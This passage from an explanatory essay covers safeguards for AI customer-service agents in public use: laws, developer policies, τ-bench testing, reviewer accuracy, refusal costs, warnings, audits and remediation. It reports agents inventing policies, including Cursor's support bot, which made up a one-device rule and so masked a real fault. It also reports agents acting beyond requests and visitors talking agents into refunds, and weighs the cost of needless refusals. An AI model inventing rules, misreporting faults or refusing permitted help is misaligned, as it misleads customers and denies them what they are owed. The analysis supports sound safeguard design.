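| Exemption if an expert reviews | FDA criteria 3 and 4, AB 3030 | The expert has the time and independence to catch errors |
| Approval before release | FINRA's rule for retail communications, Illinois treatment plans | Someone can see the message before it goes out |
| Notice | AB 3030, the EU AI Act, companion chatbot laws | People who know they are dealing with AI will be more careful |
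| Access to a human | AB 3030, EU data protection law | People know that something is wrong and that they can ask |

A right to reach a human is of little use to someone who doesn't know the answer is wrong. People see a notice before they act, but they still have to check the answer themselves. Approval before release is the only one of the four safeguards that always has an expert review the material before the reader sees it. It is also the hardest to apply to an agent that writes a new answer for each person, which is why regulators use it for brochures and treatment plans but seldom for live chat.

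These safeguards can also work together. A clinic could let its agent answer simple questions under a notice, send anything about medication to a nurse for approval, and show every patient how to reach the nurse.

### When the rules protect employees or apply to experts

Several laws directly protect employees, not just outsiders, when their employer uses AI. The EU AI Act lists systems for hiring, promotion, dismissal and monitoring workers as high-risk. When the Act's delayed duties begin, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify employees when they use AI in decisions such as promotion or dismissal.

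Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent bias audit and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The law covers tools that substantially assist human decisions as well as those that replace them, so having a manager read the output does not always exempt a tool.

These laws aren't exceptions, because not every employee checks the agent. Employment laws protect the stewardess with the badly planned roster for much the same reason that consumer laws protect the passenger.

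Other exceptions fit the pattern less well. Software that analyses an X-ray fails the FDA's first criterion, so it remains a device even if an experienced radiologist with plenty of time reads its output. This rule depends on the type of data rather than the audience, and the FDA's explanation is largely that it has long regulated such products as devices. One can also defend the rule on the ground that a radiologist cannot see how the software turned millions of pixels into a diagnosis.

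The EU also classes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity or water as high-risk, although the public may never see its output. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission similarly requires brokers with direct access to stock exchanges to place automatic limits on the orders they send. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million without any customer having read or believed anything the software produced. These rules depend on what an agent is authorized to do. An exemption for expert readers would not make sense, because the system acts before anyone can read its output.

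## Safeguards that do the work of a checking employee

A clerk who checks the agent's drafts does more than delete the invented refund rule. She also notices when a passenger's case is unusual, refuses what the fare rules don't allow and asks a supervisor when she is unsure. She reports recurring errors, and if a wrong answer has already gone out, she apologises and fixes the problem. An airline that puts the agent on its website loses all of this work and has to replace each part separately.

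### Knowing the rule

The clerk's knowledge is easier to replace when the agent has less to know. An airline can start by limiting the agent to a few subjects, such as baggage allowances, check-in times and flight status, and send everything else to staff. Software sorts each message by subject before the agent answers it. The sorting can go wrong when a message has two subjects. A passenger who asks about baggage and mentions that her father has just died may need a bereavement fare, but the software may classify her message as only a baggage question.

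An airline's agent should answer from the airline's current policy text, not from what the model learned in training. Usually a search program finds the relevant passages and gives them to the model with an instruction to use nothing else. If last year's fare rules are still among the documents it searches, the agent may quote them perfectly and still mislead the passenger. A clerk would have heard about the change from her manager. Each document therefore needs someone to keep it up to date and an expiry date after which the agent can't use it.

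An agent can have the right document and still give the wrong answer. *τ³-Bench*, from the customer-service agent company Sierra, tests models on the work of an invented bank with 698 internal documents. The best model at the test's launch in March 2026 completed about 25% of the tasks. When the testers gave models exactly the documents they needed, the best result was only about 40%. Better searching would therefore have prevented only about a fifth of the failures. The rest came from misunderstanding the documents or taking the wrong steps. These tasks are much harder than quoting a refund rule, but an airline agent also has to do more than quote a rule when a passenger's refund depends on fare class, illness and travel date.

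For questions where a mistake would be expensive, the airline can have staff write the answers in advance and restrict the model to choosing among them. The model could still pick the wrong answer, but it couldn't invent a rule about doctors' notes.

### Refusing

An airline can give its agent a written instruction never to refund more than €300, but a visitor can try to argue the agent out of it. A limit in the payment software blocks any larger refund, whatever the agent has agreed to.

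*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents at an imaginary airline and an online shop, shows the difference. The software returns an error if the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. But the agent must itself work out how many of a passenger's bags are free, and the software accepts whatever number it enters. An airline could move that calculation into the software too, since the allowance depends only on the passenger's membership and cabin class.

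Anthropic requires this kind of limit when its models control equipment that could injure someone. The equipment or a separate controller must enforce limits on things like speed, force or dose, independently of the model's output. Anthropic has no such rule for refunds, but the same reasoning applies.

The airline's payment software could check the fare class, the amount, earlier refunds on the same booking and the total the agent has paid out that day. In the earlier example, ten manipulators a month each got €300 from the website agent. A cap of €100 per refund would reduce the monthly loss from €3,000 to €1,000, though it would also send more honest passengers to a clerk. A cap on the daily total would limit the loss if a successful trick spread.

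Limits on data work in a similar way. Once the passenger identifies herself, the software gives the agent access only to her booking. A man who wants to know which flight his former wife has booked could not persuade the agent to tell him, because it cannot see her booking. But if the airline identifies passengers by surname and booking code, he could pass as her, since he may know both. Sending a one-time code to the phone number on the booking is safer, unless he still has access to her phone.

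None of these limits stop the agent from saying something false. The invented refund rule cost the passenger money even though the agent didn't make a payment or open anyone else's booking.

### Noticing the odd case and passing it on

The clerk slows down when something doesn't fit, and an agent can do some of this. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, which analyzes thousands of test conversations, describes how the strongest models searched the documents again when a customer mentioned something new, such as a medical emergency, while weaker models kept to their original plan. Many models also did more than the customer requested. Some filed a fraud dispute when the customer had only asked for a new card.

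The airline shouldn't rely on the model alone to notice unusual cases. It can set fixed triggers for handing the conversation to a person, such as any mention of a death, a request for a human, the same question asked three times, or a payment above the cap. These triggers work only if the passenger mentions what makes her case unusual, and many participants in the Oxford trial left such facts out. The agent should therefore ask a few set questions before it answers any question about refunds, as the clerk would.

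A handover can also fail because no clerk is free to take it. If 5% of the agent's 100,000 monthly conversations go to a clerk for ten minutes each, the airline needs about 830 hours of work a month, or between five and six full-time clerks. With fewer, passengers wait in a queue. There may also be no clerk on duty at midnight, when a passenger whose flight leaves at 6 a.m. urgently needs an answer. The airline could at least record when she asked and extend her deadline for changing the ticket until someone replies.

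The clerk who takes over should see the passenger's own messages as well as the agent's summary. If the summary contains the invented rule, a clerk who reads nothing else may repeat it.

### Testing whether an agent follows policy

Before opening its agent to the public, the airline needs to know how often the agent follows the rules. In the benchmark τ-bench, an agent gets a policy document and tools for searching and changing a database. Another language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see. In one task, a passenger wants to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one.

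The test has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. An attempt counts as a success only if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's messages contain any required information, such as the amount of a refund.

Yao and colleagues also wanted to measure consistency, since an airline's agent gets the same request many times. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that the agent succeeds on all *k* tries at a task, averaged over the tasks. If testers run a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is:

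pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) ÷ (ways to choose k of the n attempts)

Suppose the agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at the same refund request. Its pass^1 is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six successes and 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, so its pass^4 is 15 ÷ 70, or 21%. Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* tries works. The agent's pass@4 would be 100%, because it failed only twice. That measure suits a programmer who can run the code and keep the version that works, but the passenger gets one answer and can't tell whether it's correct.

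In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single try. When it tried each retail task eight times, it succeeded every time on only about 25% of them. Leading models now routinely pass 80% on a single try in these areas, according to Sierra, so the test of the imaginary bank is more informative. On average, each of its tasks requires 9.5 actions and information from 18.6 documents. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the paper behind the test, reproduces a document on how to keep a customer who wants to cancel a credit card. The agent must check whether she is eligible for an offer and whether she has abused earlier ones, then ask why she wants to leave.

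| Model on the banking test | One try | All four tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, best at launch in March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, later leader in Sierra's own tests | 37.4% | 20.6% |

An outside tester, Artificial Analysis, has recorded higher scores. Its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max first at the start of December 2026 with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. But the newsletter The Code reported that Artificial Analysis replaced the test in its main index in September, so the strongest recent models may never have been tested on it.

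GPT-5.5's two scores also show that it handles some tasks dependably and fails others almost every time. If it had the same 37.4% chance on every task and each try were independent, it would complete only about 2% of tasks four times in a row, but it completed 20.6%. An airline that finds the same pattern in its own tests could let the public use the agent for the tasks it handles dependably and leave the rest to clerks.

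Testers should include both requests the agent must refuse and requests it must fulfil. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the tasks in a later version of τ-bench this way. If the test included only requests to refuse, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The original scoring could miss the invented refund rule. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still pass after breaking the policy by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm. Likewise, an agent that correctly refused a refund but made up a rule about doctors' notes would leave the database as it should be. The later version also checks statements about the conversation, but only the ones its designers thought to include.

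An airline that wants the agent to answer the phone needs to test it separately on calls. In Sierra's tests, text agents with reasoning completed about 85% of tasks, while voice agents completed 26% to 38% in realistic conditions, with background noise, accents and interruptions. Mishearing one letter of a name or confirmation code often stopped the agent from identifying the caller.

### Why real customers are still needed

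A model playing the customer is usually easier for an agent to deal with than a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. At these rates, an airline that tested only with the easiest simulated customer would expect about 22 failures in 100 conversations but get about 36 with real customers.

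The simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and stay polite when the agent made mistakes. Real passengers write short messages such as "need refund" and wait for the agent to ask questions. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote but only 1% of what GPT-4o wrote when it played the customer.

People also disagreed with the automatic scores. They judged that a third of the conversations that had passed were failures or only partial successes, and that 70.6% of those that had failed were successful. Some of these may have reached acceptable solutions that the test didn't count, but a customer who gets a refund against the rules will also be satisfied. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent follows policy.

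Tests with simulated customers can underestimate or overestimate how well an agent will do with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-4o with people in four countries. On retail tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0% of the American participants.

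The same study found that the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though there were only 22 people in the second group. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. A clerk who takes a call can rephrase the caller's request in words the agent handles well. Nobody does this on the website, so the airline has to test the agent with the range of people who fly with it.

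Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons and then testing a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. At KLM, employees read every reply for a period before some went out automatically. This approach gives an airline the most realistic test because the customers are real, and the employees' review still protects them.

### Review before delivery

For the riskiest answers, the airline or hospital can still have an employee read each one before it goes out. Developers' terms increasingly require this review, and Anthropic's show how the distinction between internal and public use has changed.

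Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) required a qualified professional to review legal, medical and financial advice before it reached consumers. In June 2024, Anthropic extended the requirement to areas such as insurance, employment and housing, and to decisions about individuals. In September 2025, it added the exemption described earlier for dealings between businesses. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, preserves the clause from that period in *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*. The clause required a professional to review the advice or decision "prior to dissemination or finalization".

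In the November 2026 version, review depends instead on whether the advice goes to an individual who might rely on it or someone uses the output to carry out a decision. Anthropic also describes the reviewer more precisely. She needs the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field and a licence if the law requires one, and she remains responsible for what the individual receives.

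The same policy exempts internal drafting, research and analysis that is not itself the final recommendation. A doctor can have the model draft a treatment plan without special procedures, but a qualified person must review the plan before the patient receives it. General information is also exempt, as long as the agent doesn't apply it to the individual's circumstances. The waiver for decisions wholly in the individual's favour does not cover paying only part of an insurance claim.

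The airline's refund answers probably need no review under these terms. Ticket refunds are not on Anthropic's list of high-risk areas, and even in those areas, applying a fixed rule without judging the individual is exempt. But this exemption depends on the rule being real. If the agent invents a rule, neither the airline nor Anthropic can immediately tell, so the airline needs its other safeguards.

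OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar anyone from creating or supplying an AI tool that gives other people personal advice that normally requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The earlier wording, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, covered providing such advice more generally. The new clause is aimed at whoever offers the tool to other people, usually the deployer. "Appropriate involvement" is looser than Anthropic's requirement. A clinic might argue that a doctor who designed the agent's questions was involved, even if she never read its answers.

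OpenAI also requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, insurance and essential government services, whether the person affected is a customer or an employee. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is narrower. It requires human supervision when automated decisions in such areas would materially harm someone's rights, and it does not distinguish between public and internal use.

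A developer can enforce these terms by suspending a customer who breaks them, but it would have trouble telling whether a doctor read a message or just clicked "approve".

### When the reviewer knows less than the agent

Requiring review assumes that the reviewer will improve the answer, which is no longer a safe assumption in medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported on MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

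The study compared the AI with physicians working separately, so it didn't measure what happens when a physician reviews the AI's answer. Earlier trials give more direct evidence. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the physicians' scores, even though GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

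The dermatology experiment described earlier had a similar result. The assistant was right on 14 of the 16 questions, or 87.5%, while the physicians who saw its answers ended up right 82.6% of the time. They reached the right answer in 31 decisions where the assistant was wrong, but ended up wrong in 67 where it was right. Because the experiment used only 16 questions, the size of this difference could easily change in a larger test.

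Whether review helps depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the share of the agent's answers that are right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that she spoils. Review improves accuracy only if:

(1 − a) × c > a × f

The airline's agent is right 98% of the time. If the clerk corrects 65% of its errors, she adds 1.3 percentage points of accuracy, but she would lose all of that gain if she introduced errors into more than about 1.3% of the correct drafts. With the fare rules open in front of her, she can probably stay below that limit. If a better agent were wrong only 0.5% of the time, the limit would fall to about 0.3%.

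A physician reading a transcript has no rule to look up and is likely to spoil more correct answers. This is a reason to change her role rather than remove her. She could check for specific problems, such as a missing symptom or a sign of an emergency, and replace the diagnosis only if a colleague agrees. Some errors also do more harm than others. A reviewer who delays ten harmless answers and catches one patient with bleeding around the brain lowers the agent's average performance but greatly helps that patient.

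MAI-DxO's results also came from case files in which the system could get the information by asking for it. A patient at home may not know that it matters how suddenly her headache began, or may answer a question wrongly. Until someone tests such a system with patients, its accuracy on simulated cases is weak evidence that they can use it safely alone.

### The cost of refusing

An airline that worries about wrong answers can have its agent refuse to discuss refunds and send everyone to the phone line. Suppose 1,000 passengers ask about refunds for illness. If the agent answers with a 2% error rate and passengers catch a tenth of the errors, 18 people are misled. If it refuses and 10% of passengers give up before reaching a clerk, 100 people never learn what they were entitled to. Refusing would be better only if fewer than 1.8% gave up, or if a wrong answer did much more harm than no answer.

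In medicine, a wrong answer often does much more harm. But the people most likely to ask a chatbot about a headache at three in the morning may have no doctor to call, and "I can't give medical advice" doesn't help them. An agent that declines to diagnose the headache can still explain that a sudden, very severe one needs an ambulance. Anthropic's exemption for general information allows this. Many people, though, need help applying the information to themselves, which the exemption excludes.

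A deployer can easily overlook the harm refusals do, because people who give up on a refund they were owed seldom complain about the agent. The airline could call a sample of people the agent turned away and ask whether they found an answer elsewhere.

### Warnings

Several laws require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Anthropic requires the same of every consumer-facing chatbot, at least at the start of each session or in the interface. Knowing this may make the passenger more careful, but it doesn't help her identify which answer is wrong.

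General warnings have some effect, but a passenger who distrusts every answer also ignores the correct ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic questions and estimating quantities in images. The measures they tried, including a standing disclaimer, reduced reliance on bad advice but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the model.

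A warning attached to a particular answer seems more useful. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases like the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers.

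This works only if the agent expresses doubt about the answers it gets wrong, and an agent that invents a refund rule usually sounds certain. The airline can instead base the warning on something its software can check. If the agent's statement about doctors' notes matches no passage in the fare rules, the software can hold the reply for a clerk or tell the passenger that the rules contain no such statement.

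### Cursor's support bot

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed the company's support address and got a reply that was signed "Sam" but written by an AI. It attributed the logouts to a new policy that allowed only one device per subscription, but no such policy existed.

The user posted about it on Reddit. Readers took the reply as an official announcement, and several said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then wrote on the forum Hacker News that there was no such policy and apologised. The company refunded the user and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

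Cursor's customers were programmers, but their knowledge of software didn't help them tell that the policy in Sam's reply didn't exist. Its absence from the website could simply have meant that the company hadn't updated the page. A label on the reply might have made readers more suspicious, but they still wouldn't have known whether the policy was real.

Sam's answer also hid a fault. Cursor had recently changed how it secured logins, and Truell said the company was investigating whether that change had caused the unexpected logouts. An employee who received several complaints about them would probably have asked the engineers. By presenting the fault as a policy, the bot gave customers a reason to stop reporting it.

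### Finding errors that nobody reports

Cursor learned of its error because a customer published the reply. An airline can make errors easier to discover by sending every passenger a transcript of the conversation. Moffatt won partly because of a screenshot, and a passenger who doesn't think to take one should have the same evidence. The transcript also lets her show the answer to someone who knows the rules. It needs to include a visible way to report a mistake, since a passenger who has to search for a complaints form is likely to give up.

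The airline still has to look for errors itself, because many passengers won't recognise them. The obvious method, having clerks read a random sample of answers, is slow to find a rare error. Suppose the clerks read 500 of the 100,000 answers each month, and the agent gives the invented refund rule to ten people a day, or about 0.3% of answers. If the clerks miss the rule a third of the time they read it, they would take about a month on average to find it, and by then hundreds of passengers would have acted on it. The first report from a passenger would arrive in about ten days.

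The same 500 readings are far more effective if the airline sorts the answers by subject. If the agent deals with 100 subjects, clerks can read one answer on each subject every six days, and they would find the refund rule after about six days on average. If each clerk judges independently, the chance of missing it in all five readings that month is about 0.5%. But one clerk who wrongly remembers that the airline accepts doctors' notes could miss it all five times, so the airline should rotate the readers and give them the fare rules.

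Audits also find people who don't complain. Clerks who read a sample of conversations where the agent said no can find passengers who were entitled to a refund but never applied for one.

### Putting it right

When a clerk discovers that she has given a caller the wrong rule, she can phone him back. If an agent makes the same mistake, the airline needs records that link each answer to the passenger's contact details and the documents the agent used. It can then find everyone who asked about illness while the agent was giving the wrong answer. The search should be by subject, because a search for the exact words "doctor's note" would miss passengers to whom the agent described a "medical certificate".

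If the first report arrives after ten days, about 100 people will have asked and 90 will have acted on the rule. Some will not yet have paid for a doctor's note, and others may still be able to change their travel date. The passenger in the original example learned the truth after three weeks, when it was too late for that. The airline can't contact visitors who never gave a name or a booking code, which is a reason to offer to email a transcript at the end of every chat. Keeping these records means holding more personal data, including messages about illness and death, so the airline needs to set a date for deleting them.

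An apology doesn't reimburse passengers, but the airline can honour what the agent promised, as it might if a clerk had made the mistake. Refunding 90 passengers €300 each would cost €27,000, which gives the airline a strong reason to find the next error sooner. Honouring the promise would also spare passengers a legal argument about whether they should have checked what the agent told them.

Honouring every promise an agent makes would invite people to manipulate it. The visitor who got a chatbot to agree to a $1 car could not reasonably have believed that the dealer meant it. An airline could honour any promise that an ordinary passenger would have believed, up to the amount a clerk may approve alone, and have a person examine larger claims. Some false answers contain no promise, such as when a chatbot tells a patient who needs an ambulance to lie down in a dark room, or wrongly tells someone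 she has no claim. The deployer has to contact the people who received these answers and give them the right one.

### Settings for the airline's agent

The settings below apply to the same agent in the call centre and on the website. The amounts and intervals are examples that an airline would adjust after seeing its own errors.

| Safeguard | Internal use: drafts for clerks | Public use: the website |
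|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any subject the clerk is trained in | Subjects on which the agent passed repeated tests |
| Source of answers | Current fare rules, open beside the draft | Current fare rules, with the passage shown; fixed wording for refunds |
| Refunds | Clerk approves each one; software enforces her limit | Software allows up to €100 and sets a daily total |
| Passenger data | Bookings the clerk needs, with a log of each search | Only the verified passenger's booking |
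| Unusual cases | Clerk decides and can ask a supervisor | Set questions and fixed triggers; a clerk takes over with the full conversation |
| Tests before launch | Clerks try it, with planted errors to measure what they catch | Repeated policy tests, then a trial with varied real passengers |
| Review before delivery | Every draft | Answers that match no passage in the rules, and high-risk advice |
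| Refusals | Clerk finds the answer elsewhere | Agent gives the general rule and a contact; deadline extended until a clerk replies |
| Disclosure | Drafts marked as AI-written | Notice at the start, and a specific warning on doubtful answers |
| Transcript | Kept with the passenger's file | Also sent to the passenger, with a way to report errors |
| Audit | Monthly sample, including drafts approved within seconds | One answer per subject every six days, plus a sample of refusals |
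| After an error | Clerk reports it; airline corrects the rule and any replies already sent | Airline corrects the rule, contacts everyone who asked and honours believable promises up to a clerk's limit |
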